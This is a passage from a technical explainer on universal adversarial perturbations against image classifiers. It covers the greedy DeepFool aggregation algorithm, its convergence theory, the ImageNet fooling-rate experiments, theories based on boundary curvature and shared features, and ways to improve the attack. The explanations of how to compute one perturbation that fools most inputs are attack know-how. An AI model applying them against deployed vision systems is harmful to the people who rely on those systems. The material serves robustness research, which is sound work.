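A norm budget also fits this scheme. The vectors within the budget form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), and P is the projection onto it. If the budget is too small, the sets have no point in common. Gubin, Polyak and Raik proved in 1967 that the projections then settle into a repeating cycle if the sets are convex and at least one is bounded, as Censor and Zaknoon recount in *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018).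 The loop in the two-input example with a budget of 2 is such a cycle.

Shorter steps would not make the attack succeed in that example. Censor and Zaknoon describe a 1983 result for systems of linear equations. As the steps become very short, the points of the cycle draw together at the point that minimises the sum of the squared distances to all the conditions. The corresponding point in the example is about (0.89, 1.79), which is close to both boundaries but crosses neither, so it would not help an attacker. The classical method is meant to satisfy every condition, whereas a universal attack needs to satisfy as many as possible and can leave the rest unsatisfied.

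### Why the guarantee does not cover real classifiers

Even with an unlimited budget, the convergence proof does not apply to an ordinary network, because perturbations in many directions can change an image's label. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region where an image keeps its label as a convex polyhedron, and crossing any face changes the label. The perturbations that change the label therefore form a union of half-spaces, one for each face, which is generally not convex. Censor and Zenios point out that their method for convex sets cannot handle the complement of a convex set.

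The algorithm can loop forever even when some perturbation fools every input. For example, suppose the perturbation v is a single number that fools input A if v ≥ 1 or v ≤ −4, and fools input B if v ≤ −1 or v ≥ 4. Starting from 0, the algorithm moves to 1, the nearest value that fools A. From there it moves to −1 to fool B, because −1 is 2 away and 4 is 3 away. The nearest value that fools A is then 1 again, so the algorithm alternates between 1 and −1 forever, although v = 4 fools both inputs. If it had started at 3, it would have reached 4 in one step.

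Theorems about such sets guarantee convergence only from a good starting point. *Union Averaged Operators with Applications to Proximal Algorithms for Min-Convex Functions* (2018) proves that cyclic projections onto finite unions of convex sets converge if they start close enough to a suitable solution. In *The Method of Alternating Relaxed Projections for two nonconvex sets*, Bauschke, Phan and Wang (2013) warn that the method can get stuck if it starts too far away, and they suggest shorter steps to enlarge the region from which it converges. Greedy aggregation always starts at v = 0, and nobody knows in advance whether a universal perturbation is close enough to that point.

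Curved boundaries weaken the guarantee further. Censor and Zenios describe a version of the method for nonlinear equations that takes the same step, −f∇f/‖∇f‖², as DeepFool does for two classes. This version converges only locally. DeepFool also only approximates the nearest boundary point.

These results don't settle whether greedy aggregation will succeed on a real network, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

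### The 2016 experiment

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on six undefended ImageNet networks, all designed between 2012 and 2015. For each network, they computed v from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and added it to the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used to compute it. The budgets were 2000 in the ℓ2 norm and 10 in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

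| Network | ℓ2, sample | ℓ2, validation | ℓ∞, sample | ℓ∞, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| VGG-F | 85.9 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| VGG-16 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 84.0 |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, the validation rates range from 77.8% to 93.7%. Under either norm, the validation rates differ from those on the sample by at most 2.4 points, so v worked almost as well on new images as on those used to compute it. This was surprising because the algorithm computes each step for a single image, and nothing in it directly favours vectors that work on other images.

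The algorithm stops once it reaches its target, so the rates are not upper limits. A different target or more passes might have given higher rates.

The ℓ∞ budget allows vectors nearly twice as long as the ℓ2 budget does, yet the ℓ∞ fooling rates are lower for four of the six networks. One possible reason is that the algorithm computes steps that are short in the ℓ2 norm and then clips them to fit the ℓ∞ norm.

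### How many images the attack needs

For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also varied the sample size. Under the ℓ∞ budget, a v computed on only 500 images fooled more than 30% of the validation set, compared with 78.9% for one computed on 10,000. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least half of them had no image in the smaller sample. This v evidently exploits something that is not specific to the classes it was computed on.

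A small student replication by Radji (2022), *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, had less success. It used VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, and a collection of photographs in 20 classes. With 1,000 images and an ℓ2 budget of 2000, the algorithm reached a fooling rate of 56%, below its target of 80%. The rate was about 40% over the whole validation set, which suggests that v fitted the sample better than it fitted other images.

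Radji attributed the missed target to the small sample. That is a good explanation for a weak result on new images, but a less convincing one for missing the target on the sample itself, because v had fewer images to fool. The network or its broad classes may also have contributed.

### Many different solutions

The order of the inputs matters on ImageNet, as it did in the two-input example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample five ways and computed a universal perturbation for GoogLeNet from each order. The five patterns look alike, but as vectors they are nearly perpendicular. The normalised inner product of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For any two of the patterns it never exceeded 0.1, which means an angle of at least 84 degrees.

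The patterns may still be related. Two random vectors with 150,528 entries typically have an inner product of only about 0.003, so a value near 0.1 would indicate a common component. But the small inner products do mean that a network has many universal perturbations. Fine-tuning a network on universal perturbations gave only limited protection, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed to the perturbations' diversity.

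### Dominant labels

The attacker doesn't choose a target class, but most of the perturbed images end up in a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this for GoogLeNet by drawing a graph with one point for each label and an arrow from label i to label j if the perturbation v moved most images of class i into class j. The graph consisted of separate groups, and within each group nearly all the arrows led to the same label. The researchers called these labels dominant.

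Some groups make intuitive sense, such as one made up largely of household objects, including pillow, refrigerator, wardrobe and window shade. But another links great grey owl, leopard, digital clock and space shuttle, which have no obvious connection. Radji found dominant labels in the 20-class network as well, and images there also tended to move between related classes such as cat and dog.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesized that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space and are therefore easy to reach from many starting points. They did not measure these regions.

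A linear classifier would show a similar pattern. If the score of class k is w_k·x + b_k, adding v changes it by w_k·v for every image x. The class whose score rises most therefore gains on every other class for all images, and a large enough v makes it the prediction for nearly all of them. A deep network isn't linear, so v can favour different classes in different parts of the image space, which would fit a graph with several dominant labels.

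### Would a simpler vector do as well?

A high fooling rate would be less remarkable if any vector of the same size could achieve it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared v with five alternatives on CaffeNet:

- a random vector
- the DeepFool perturbation for one randomly chosen image
- the fast gradient sign perturbation for one such image
- the sum of the per-input perturbations for all images in the sample
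- the average of the ImageNet images

They scaled every vector to the same ℓ2 norm and measured its fooling rate on the validation set. At a norm of 2000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of the images, and a random vector did so on about 10%. According to the paper's conference poster, none of the five alternatives exceeded 45%.

A perturbation computed for a single image is far less effective than a universal one, even when enlarged to the full budget. It points towards a boundary near that image, and this direction is only moderately useful for other images.

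Adding up DeepFool's outputs uses the same images as greedy aggregation, but at the same length the sum fools at most about half as many images. This is because the attacker computes each perturbation in the sum from the original image, without regard to the others. Many similar images then contribute many similar vectors, which can drown out the rest.

The two-input example is too symmetrical to show this, because the sum of the two separate perturbations, (0.4, 0.8), points in the same direction as the solution (1, 2). If we add a second copy of input 1, the sum becomes (1.4, 0.8), for which −0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ equals −0.2. Scaling the sum up makes this value more negative, so it will never fool input 2. Greedy aggregation reaches (1, 0) after the first copy and skips the second, because (1, 0) already fools it. It then continues towards (1, 2) as before.

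Besides skipping some inputs, greedy aggregation recomputes each step from x + v, makes repeated passes and enforces the budget throughout. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes, only that the plain sum of per-input perturbations is a poor universal attack.

Random vectors are weak because, in a space of d dimensions, each has only about 1/√d of its length in any given direction, including the direction of an image's boundary normal. To cross a flat boundary at distance ‖r‖, a random vector must therefore be roughly √d times as long as the shortest perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the required length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, ten times the budget of 2000. Similarly, in Radji's experiment, a random vector needed a norm of 10,000 to fool the 40% of images that the universal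 perturbation fooled at a norm of 2000.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that if the boundary normals near different images were unrelated, even the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one. The vector they found is ten times shorter, so the boundaries around different images must have directions in common.

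## Why can one vector cross the boundaries of many inputs?

The simplest case of boundaries with a common direction is a linear classifier with two classes. It has one flat boundary, so the normal is the same everywhere. DeepFool would move every image along this normal, with images on opposite sides of the boundary moving in opposite directions.

That exception limits how many labels one vector can change. Suppose the classifier labels half of all images "cat" and half "dog", and every image lies a distance of 1 from the boundary. A vector slightly longer than 1, pointing from the cat side to the dog side, changes every "cat" label to "dog". The "dog" labels stay the same, so the fooling rate is 50%, and a longer vector would not raise it.

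For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, distinguish universal directions from universal vectors. Adding a universal vector v changes the label of most images. For a universal direction, it is enough that at least one of x + v and x − v gets a new label for most images x. The cat-and-dog classifier has a direction that works for every image but no vector that changes the label of more than half of them. An attacker who adds v without seeing the input cannot choose the sign to suit it, and so needs a universal vector.

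The limit of one half disappears when there are more than two classes, because a long enough v gives every image the label of the class whose score it raises most. With 1,000 equally common classes, only the images already in that class keep their label, so the fooling rate could reach 99.9%. So even a linear classifier can have universal vectors, but they may have to be very long.

### Do boundary normals point in similar directions?

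In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether the normals around different images have directions in common. They ran DeepFool on n validation images for CaffeNet, scaled each perturbation to length 1 and made the results the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖₂ … r(x_n)/‖r(x_n)‖₂ ]

They then computed the singular values of N. The first singular vector is the direction that captures the most of the columns, and the first singular value measures how much it captures. Each later singular vector is the best direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the columns are identical up to their sign, so only one singular value is above zero. If the columns pointed in unrelated directions, the singular values would fall slowly.

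The singular values of CaffeNet's matrix of boundary normals fell quickly, so the normals lie largely in the span of a small number of directions. To test whether an attacker could use this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of norm 2000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled nearly 38% of a separate set of images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole image space.

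A rough calculation shows why restricting the random vector to 100 dimensions helps. A random vector of length 2000 typically has a component of 2000/√100 = 200 along any given direction in those 100 dimensions, compared with only about 5 in all 150,528 dimensions. The length of 20,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give for random vectors implies that a typical image is about 52 from the boundary, which is well below 200 but far above 5. If every image were at that distance from one flat boundary, and all the normals lay within the 100 dimensions, the random vector would cross the boundary for about 40% of images. The close match with 38% is partly luck, because real distances vary and the 100 dimensions do not fully contain the normals.

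Since DeepFool's perturbations can be far from perpendicular to the boundary, a matrix like N may describe DeepFool's output more than the boundary. The 38% fooling rate was measured directly, so it doesn't depend on this. But greedy aggregation reached 85% at the same norm, so a random mixture of the shared directions fools far fewer inputs than a well-chosen one.

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test on MNIST, using fast gradient sign perturbations instead of DeepFool's. Random vectors from the span of five singular vectors fooled the network on 36% of images on average, compared with 1.7% for an adversarially trained network. The singular values also fell more slowly for the adversarially trained network, which suggests that its normals were less alike. The lower fooling rate alone doesn't show this,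 because adversarial training makes a network harder to fool in any direction.

### How long must the vector be if boundaries are flat?

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a theorem about flat boundaries and shared normals. It measures length in units of the distance to the boundary and assumes, for simplicity, that this distance is 1 for every image. There are two further assumptions:

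1. The normals almost lie in a subspace S of m dimensions. Projecting any r(x) onto S keeps at least a share 1 − η of its length.
2. The boundaries are flat enough. If v is no longer than ρ and has a component of at least 1 along r(x), in either direction, then x + v or x − v gets a new label.

The theorem then guarantees a universal direction for at least 1 − δ of images, with a vector no longer than

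ρ = √(e·m) / (δ(1 − η))

where e is about 2.718. The required length therefore grows with the square root of m.

The proof picks v at random among the vectors of length ρ in S. For any one image, the component of v along the normal is typically about ρ/√m, and ρ is large enough for this component to reach 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. The share of images that change label, averaged over all choices of v, is therefore at least 1 − δ. At least one v must do as well as the average, so a suitable v exists. The argument doesn't identify the best v or use the fact that some choices are better than others.

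For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the normals are differences between the classes' weight vectors, w_i − w_j, so they span at most 999 dimensions. With m = 999, η = 0 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 260. The table compares this bound with three other lengths for ImageNet-sized images.

| Vector | Length, in units of the distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| Universal perturbation found in 2016 | about 40 |
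| Theorem for 1,000 linear classes, δ = 0.2 | about 260 |
| Random vector, by the √d rule | about 390 |
| The theorem's formula with m = d, δ = 0.2 | about 3,200 |

The ratio of 40 is the budget of 2000 divided by 52. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) reports an average DeepFool perturbation of 64 on AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet, which would lower the ratio to about 31. The percentages in the DeepFool paper would lower it to about 15.

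The theorem's bound of 260 is not comparable with the 390 from the √d rule, because the bound includes a factor of √e/δ, about 8, to make sure that 80% of images change label. The √d rule, which *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves for linear classifiers with random weights, gives only the scale of the required noise. The 260 should instead be compared with 3,200, which is what the theorem's formula gives for the whole image space. Confining the normals to 999 dimensions therefore shortens the vector by a factor of about 12.

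The actual perturbation is still more than six times shorter than the bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that flat boundaries only partly explain deep networks' vulnerability. They add that the normals of a deep network typically span more dimensions than there are classes, which would make the bound even larger than 260.

The gap is weaker evidence against flat boundaries than it seems, because 260 is an upper bound for a randomly chosen vector, and upper bounds can be far too high. A sharper calculation for the same random vector gives about 125, and a carefully chosen vector could be even shorter.

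Another weakness of the theorem is that it guarantees only a direction. If x + v or x − v gets a new label for 80% of images, then v or −v must work for at least 40%, but the theorem guarantees no more than that for a single vector. It also assumes flatness up to a distance of 260 units, or about 13,500 on ImageNet, which is over a quarter of the norm of an average image. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but there is little reason to expect that a deep network does.

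### What changes if boundaries curve?

A boundary is positively curved in some direction if it bends towards the image on both sides. Suppose an image is at the origin and the gap between another class's score and its own is

g = t + 0.01s² − 1

where t and s measure movement in two perpendicular directions. The gap is −1 at the image, and the label changes when it rises above zero. The nearest boundary point is at t = 1, so the boundary normal points along t. But moving 10 units along s also reaches the boundary, and so does moving 10 units the other way. With a flat boundary, where g = t − 1, no amount of movement along s would change the label.

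Suppose many images have boundaries of this shape, with different directions t but the same s. One vector slightly longer than 10 along s moves all of these images across their boundaries, even if the boundaries' normals have nothing in common. It works with either sign, so it is a universal vector and not just a universal direction.

The second theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues generalises this. It assumes a subspace S of m dimensions in which the boundaries around almost all images are positively curved in most directions. The number κ measures how sharply they bend at the least, and β is the largest chance, for any image, that a random direction in S isn't curved enough. Distances to the boundary are again 1. There is then a vector no longer than

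ρ = √(2 log(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

that fools the classifier on at least 1 − δ − β of images, where log is the natural logarithm.

The term 1/√κ is the distance to the boundary when moving sideways, which is 10 in the example. The other term is a safety margin for random vectors that point slightly away from the nearest boundary point and so have to be longer. The margin shrinks as m grows, because in more dimensions a random vector has a smaller component along any particular direction. In the flat theorem, the same fact made the required vector longer, because only that component carried the image across the boundary.

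For the illustrative values κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 34, so gentle curvature would be enough to explain a universal perturbation of length 40. The theorem requires the curved shape to persist out to the length of v, but the normals need not have anything in common.

### A test on CIFAR-10

The theorem suggests a way to make universal perturbations, which is to find the shared curved directions and draw random vectors from them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on a LeNet network trained on CIFAR-10:

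1. They took 100 training images and found the nearest boundary point for each.
2. At each point, they computed the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary bends in every direction.
3. They averaged the 100 matrices and kept the m directions with the largest average curvature.
4. They drew random vectors from the span of these directions and scaled them to a fifth of the norm at which random noise fools most images.

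When m was small, the boundaries around 1,000 validation images were also positively curved in these directions on average. The random vectors fooled nearly 85% of validation images, about as many as greedy aggregation, which needed at least 2,000 training images to reach that rate.

Random vectors from the span of the boundary normals did not reach such high rates. This is expected if each image has a single flat boundary, because a random vector points away from that boundary half the time, so it can fool at most half the images on average. A rate of 85% requires boundaries on both sides of most images. Positive curvature provides that, but several flat boundaries with different classes could too, so the fooling rate alone doesn't prove that the boundaries are curved.

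Cross-sections of the boundary provide more direct evidence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted the boundary in the plane containing an image's normal and a universal perturbation that greedy aggregation had found for CaffeNet or LeNet. The boundary curved strongly towards the image in these planes but was almost flat in cross-sections along random directions. Greedy aggregation had found the curved directions even though it does not search for curvature.

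### Why normals alone can miss the best direction

In the example with t and s, DeepFool starts at the image and follows the gradient of g, which is (1, 0.02s). At s = 0 this is (1, 0), so DeepFool moves only along t. In a matrix of such normals, every s component would be zero, and so would the s component of their sum. An attack that relies only on normals computed at the original images could therefore miss the one direction that works for all of them.

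Greedy aggregation partly avoids this because it computes each new step from x + v. Suppose v already has a component of 5 along s. For the next image, the gap is −0.75 and the gradient is (1, 0.1), so DeepFool's step is about 0.74 along t and 0.07 along s. Every image adds a little along s with the same sign, while the direction t differs from image to image, so the steps along it do not accumulate in the same way. As the component along s grows, the steps turn further towards s.

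In this idealised case, a v with no component along s would never acquire one. Real images are unlikely to sit exactly where the gradient along s is zero, so the first few probably give v its initial component. That would also help to explain why shuffling the images gives such different perturbations, because the early images would determine which of the curved directions begins to grow. This explanation also fits the poor result for the plain sum of DeepFool perturbations, but nobody has tested it separately from the others.

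### How curved are real boundaries?

Other researchers have explained universal perturbations by the linearity of networks rather than by curvature. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) outlines their view that networks behave much like linear classifiers, that adversarial perturbations line up with the weight vectors, and that different networks learn similar functions. If so, a perturbation that works on one image should also work on other images and other networks.

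Gupta and colleagues tested directly whether a network's decision boundaries on MNIST are flat. For each pair of digits, they found points on the boundary by moving in a straight line from an image of one digit to an adversarial version that the network classified as the other. They then fitted a flat surface to these points. For 38 of the 81 boundaries they tested, the fit had an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit.

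They also built an attack that assumes the network is linear. It removes the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, so that the network reduces to a single matrix. A formula then gives the perturbation for each class without any training images. These perturbations fooled five ImageNet networks on 34% to 52% of images, compared with 8% to 10% for random perturbations. However, the attacker has to know each image's class, so each perturbation is universal only within a class.

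Removing the activation functions tests how much of the attack's success a linear model can explain. Gupta and colleagues compared the attack, which removes these functions, with a version that keeps them and uses the gradient at each image. Without them, the success rate rose from 81% to 87% on MNIST, but it fell from 84% to 52% on CIFAR-10 and from 96% to 46% on VGG-16. A linear model therefore works well for MNIST but misses about half of the effect on photographs. The finding that many boundaries are nearly flat also comes from MNIST, where a linear explanation is most likely to hold.

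The curved-boundary theorem requires curvature in only a few directions out of thousands, so it is compatible with nearly flat boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves found that the boundary is approximately flat in most directions. A flat surface could fit such a boundary well and still miss the few curved directions that the theorem requires.

Curvature is hard to define for many networks because their activation functions have a sharp corner, which makes the boundary a patchwork of flat pieces. Its curvature is zero within each piece and undefined where two pieces meet. Jetley and colleagues explain that researchers instead compare gradients at points a small distance apart, which in effect measures the curvature of a smoothed boundary. A boundary can therefore be flat at very close range but curved over the distance a universal perturbation covers.

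In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training networks with smooth activation functions on CIFAR-10. They found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature over all directions tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bent away from the image more than towards it. So boundaries don't generally wrap around images, but the theorem only requires that many images share some positively curved directions. Paiton and colleagues looked for directions separately for each image, so their results don't show how many are shared.

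They also criticise the curvature formulas in earlier work, including one in Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis. Every curvature of a sphere of radius r should be 1/r, but the earlier formulas gave other values. The thesis formula, as printed, omits a step that scales the gradient to length 1, and its errors were often very large. A similar formula from another group includes this step. Its reported errors are exactly those produced by counting an extra curvature of zero in the direction perpendicular to the surface, so its curvatures along the surface were correct. Some published curvature values may therefore be wrong, but the fooling rate of 85% on CIFAR-10 does not depend on them.

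Paiton and colleagues also found that an image has boundaries nearby in many directions. For each image, they searched for the closest boundary, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance grew only slowly. Perturbations of length 0.25 (for pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 95% to 2% in the closest direction and to 10% in the tenth. Having so many directions available makes it more likely that different images share one, so universal perturbations are less surprising.

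### Are the shared directions features?

The geometric accounts do not explain why training would produce shared directions. Jetley and colleagues argue that the network uses these directions to recognise classes. They took one class at a time, such as "frog" in CIFAR-10, and found the directions in which its boundary curved most on average. Then they moved images along each direction and recorded the class scores.

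Moving images along the most positively curved direction for a class raised that class's score by a similar amount for nearly all images. For example, a deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes added was classified as a frog. Moving along negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class, and moving along flat directions had almost no effect. The effect of a direction depended little on the rest of the image, which is the property a universal perturbation needs.

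Jetley and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on these directions for ordinary images by removing everything else from the images. In many cases, the network classified about as well as before using only a fairly small number of the most curved directions. DeepFool, fast gradient sign and universal perturbations were all concentrated in the same directions. On this view, a universal perturbation adds a large amount of what the network uses to identify a class. This would explain the dominant labels, because each direction corresponds to a particular class.

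The response was also roughly symmetrical, in that subtracting the pattern often pushed images into the same class as adding it. A linear classifier can't behave this way, because if adding a pattern raises a score, subtracting it must lower that score. As in the earlier example, the score depends on s², so the boundary curves towards the image on both sides. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn this symmetry from photographs because contrast can be reversed without changing the object. For example, a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. In MNIST the contrast is fixed, so a network doesn't have to learn the symmetry, which may be one reason a linear model does so well there.

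One of their results complicates the case against normals. When they replaced the curved directions with the singular vectors of a stack of DeepFool perturbations, classification accuracy followed the same pattern, so DeepFool's steps contain much of the relevant information. The 2017 experiment instead measured how many images a random vector from each subspace fools. The normals may span the useful directions without showing which of them work for most images when added with the same sign.

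### Universal and per-input perturbations compared

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, reached a similar conclusion without using boundaries. They gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two as separate inputs, and compared the 1,000 class scores for each. If the scores for the sum correlate strongly with those for the perturbation, the perturbation dominates.

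The first test of the method used 1,000 pairs of ordinary images. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum of the two images the same label as one of them, and the correlations correctly indicated which one in 96% of these cases.

When a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" was added to an image, the scores for the sum correlated with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the image. Untargeted universal perturbations also influenced the scores more than the image did, but by a smaller margin. With per-input perturbations, the scores still resembled those for the original image, even though the label had changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and the image acts as noise, while a per-input perturbation forms features only in combination with its image.

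Zhang and colleagues computed their universal perturbations by loss maximisation, not with DeepFool. Some dominance is also to be expected from a targeted perturbation, since the attacker optimises it to produce the same class on every image. However, their idea did lead to a new attack. If images are only noise, an attacker should be able to use unrelated ones, and the targeted universal perturbations they computed from a substitute dataset worked about as well as those computed from the original training data.

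In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared targeted universal and per-input perturbations on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. They found that universal perturbations capture less of what the network has learned than per-input ones do.

The universal perturbations looked more meaningful to people. With their contrast increased, they showed shapes like bird heads or the outlines of cars, and small patches with recognisable shapes were the most effective on their own. They also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas the effect of per-input perturbations fell to chance level (10%) after a shift of more than eight pixels.

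Park and colleagues then measured how much a new network could learn from per-input perturbations and from universal ones. They added perturbations to images, relabelled each image with the class its perturbation aimed at, and trained a network on the result. Since the target classes were random, only the perturbations carried information about the labels. The network trained on per-input perturbations classified 74.5% of normal test images correctly, while the one trained on universal perturbations classified 23.2% correctly.

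Accuracy fell gradually as Park and colleagues computed each perturbation to work on more images at once, to 57.4% with 8 images and 21.8% with 32. Requiring a perturbation to work on many images apparently excludes most of the features that networks use. Per-input perturbations are also much more varied, which may account for part of the difference. Still, 23.2% is well above chance, so universal perturbations do contain some real class features, as Jetley and colleagues argue, but only a small share of them.

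### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The three explanations make different predictions, which the table compares with the main observations.

| Observation | Flat boundaries with shared normals | Shared positive curvature | Shared class features |
|---|---|---|---|
| v works on images not used to compute it | Explained | Explained | Explained |
| v is much shorter than random noise would have to be | Partly explained | Explained if the curvature is large enough | No prediction of length |
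| Many nearly perpendicular vectors work | Explained if the normals span many dimensions | Explained | Explained if classes have several features |
| Most images end up in a few classes | Explained for linear classifiers with many classes | Not explained by the theorem | Explained |
| Adding and subtracting a pattern can lead to the same class | Contradicted for linear classifiers | Compatible | Explained if the network ignores the sign of contrast |

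The symmetrical response is the clearest evidence against a purely linear explanation. The curvature and feature explanations are easier to reconcile with each other. If a class score rises whichever way an image moves along a direction, the boundary with that class curves towards the image on both sides. The feature then explains why so many images share this curvature.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with part of this explanation, arguing that strong features are enough without curvature. A feature with a one-sided response could produce a universal vector across a flat boundary, provided the images start in other classes. But the experiments by Zhang and colleagues don't measure curvature, so they can't show that it is absent. The evidence for shared curvature is also narrow, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the full test on LeNet with CIFAR-10 and relied mainly on cross-sections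 of CaffeNet and VGG-16 for ImageNet.

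## Where does adding up boundary steps fail, and what repairs it?

Greedy aggregation works on undefended networks, but it wastes much of its computation. Each DeepFool step uses only one image and its nearest boundary, and the loop never compares how much the step helps on that image with how much it reduces the perturbation's effect on others.

### Progress that later steps undo

Suppose v already fools image i, whose boundary normal n_i has length 1, and the algorithm adds a step Δv for another image. This moves image i by Δv·n_i relative to its boundary. If the product is negative, image i moves back toward the boundary, and if it moves further than its margin (its distance past the boundary), it regains its original label. The algorithm detects this only when it next visits image i or recomputes the fooling rate.

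DeepFool leaves a small margin because it stops as soon as the label changes and then lengthens the perturbation by only 2%. After a step of length 1, a flat boundary is 0.02 behind the image. A later step of the same length moves the image back across the boundary if it makes an angle of more than about 91 degrees with n_i. The margin can be larger on real networks, since most of DeepFool's perturbations for ResNet-18 still worked after being shortened by 10%.

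A single step in an unrelated direction does little damage. In 150,528 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves image i by only 0.0026 along its normal. About 60 such steps would produce a typical drift of 0.02, and half the time that drift would be in the harmless direction. But when two images' normals point in partly opposite directions, a single step for one can undo the progress made for the other.

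A larger overshoot is the simplest repair. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* lets the user set the overshoot. For flat boundaries, the convergence theorem for successive projections holds for any step shorter than twice the distance to the boundary. A step 1.5 times that distance would leave a margin of half the distance, though it would use up the norm budget sooner.

The outer loop may never converge, so the toolbox limits the number of passes. When a run reaches that limit, the algorithm as printed returns the latest v, even if an earlier one fooled more images. Keeping a copy of the best v so far would avoid this with almost no overhead.

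### Choosing which images to give up

A harder problem remains even if every boundary is flat and every step is exact. Let d_i be the distance from image i to its boundary. Then v fools image i if

n_i·v ≥ d_i

and the attacker wants a v within the budget that satisfies as many of these inequalities as possible. If some v satisfies all of them, successive projections will approach it. Otherwise the attacker has to decide which images to give up.

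This is the maximum feasible subsystem problem. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) defines it as finding the largest group of inequalities in an unsatisfiable system that one solution can satisfy. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size, and it is also hard to solve approximately. A norm budget doesn't make the problem easier in general, because a large enough budget has no effect on it.

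Without a limit on the perturbation's size, an attacker can easily satisfy at least half of the inequalities. If v is not perpendicular to any of the normals, either v or −v has a positive component along at least half of them. Making that vector long enough moves the corresponding images across their boundaries.

Doing better than half can be very hard. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) is about separating two classes of points with a flat boundary when some labels are wrong. This leads to the same kind of inequalities, with each normal replaced by a point multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its label. Even if some flat boundary classifies nearly all points correctly, finding one that does slightly better than chance is NP-hard. So a vector could exist that fools the classifier on almost every image, while no efficient method is sure to find one that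 fools it on 51%.

The difficulty remains even when v is restricted to a few shared directions. With n inequalities in d dimensions, the number of regions an exhaustive search may have to examine grows in proportion to n^d. With 10,000 images and 100 directions, there could be about 10^242 regions. *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (2009) proves a result implying that the exponent of n probably has to depend on d.

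These results describe the worst case, and trained networks are evidently much easier to attack because their boundary normals have directions in common. Still, the results mean that no repair can be guaranteed to find the best possible v for every network. They also point to a weakness of greedy aggregation, which never drops an image. If an image's normal opposes most of the others, the algorithm returns to it and pulls v back on every pass.

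### Steps that the projection cuts off

DeepFool usually takes the shortest step in the ℓ2 norm, while most universal attacks use an ℓ∞ budget. Suppose the budget is 10, the perturbation v is (10, 4), and an image changes label when 3v₁ + v₂, currently 34, reaches 39. DeepFool takes the step (1.5, 0.5), which reaches the boundary at (11.5, 4.5). The projection then clips v to (10, 4.5), which lowers the value to 34.5 and removes nine tenths of the step's effect.

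The vector (10, 9) is within the budget and fools the image. Without updates from other images, greedy aggregation would approach this vector, but each visit to the image would close only a tenth of the remaining gap. DeepFool's ℓ∞ version would add 1.25 to both entries and close a quarter of the gap. Neither version accounts for v₁ having reached its limit, which leaves only v₂ able to grow.

The toolbox implements only the ℓ2 version of DeepFool, so the mismatch arises whenever a user combines it with an ℓ∞ budget. The toolbox's universal attack accepts a step if it changes the image's label, but checks this before the projection. The step added to v after the projection may therefore not change any image's label.

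Inputs also have a valid range, so v cannot always be added in full. A white pixel with the value 255, for example, cannot become 10 units brighter. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding v pushed almost every recording outside the valid range, even with a small perturbation budget. Clipping the result brings it back into range, but each recording then receives a slightly different perturbation from the one the algorithm computed.

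### Choosing steps that agree with v

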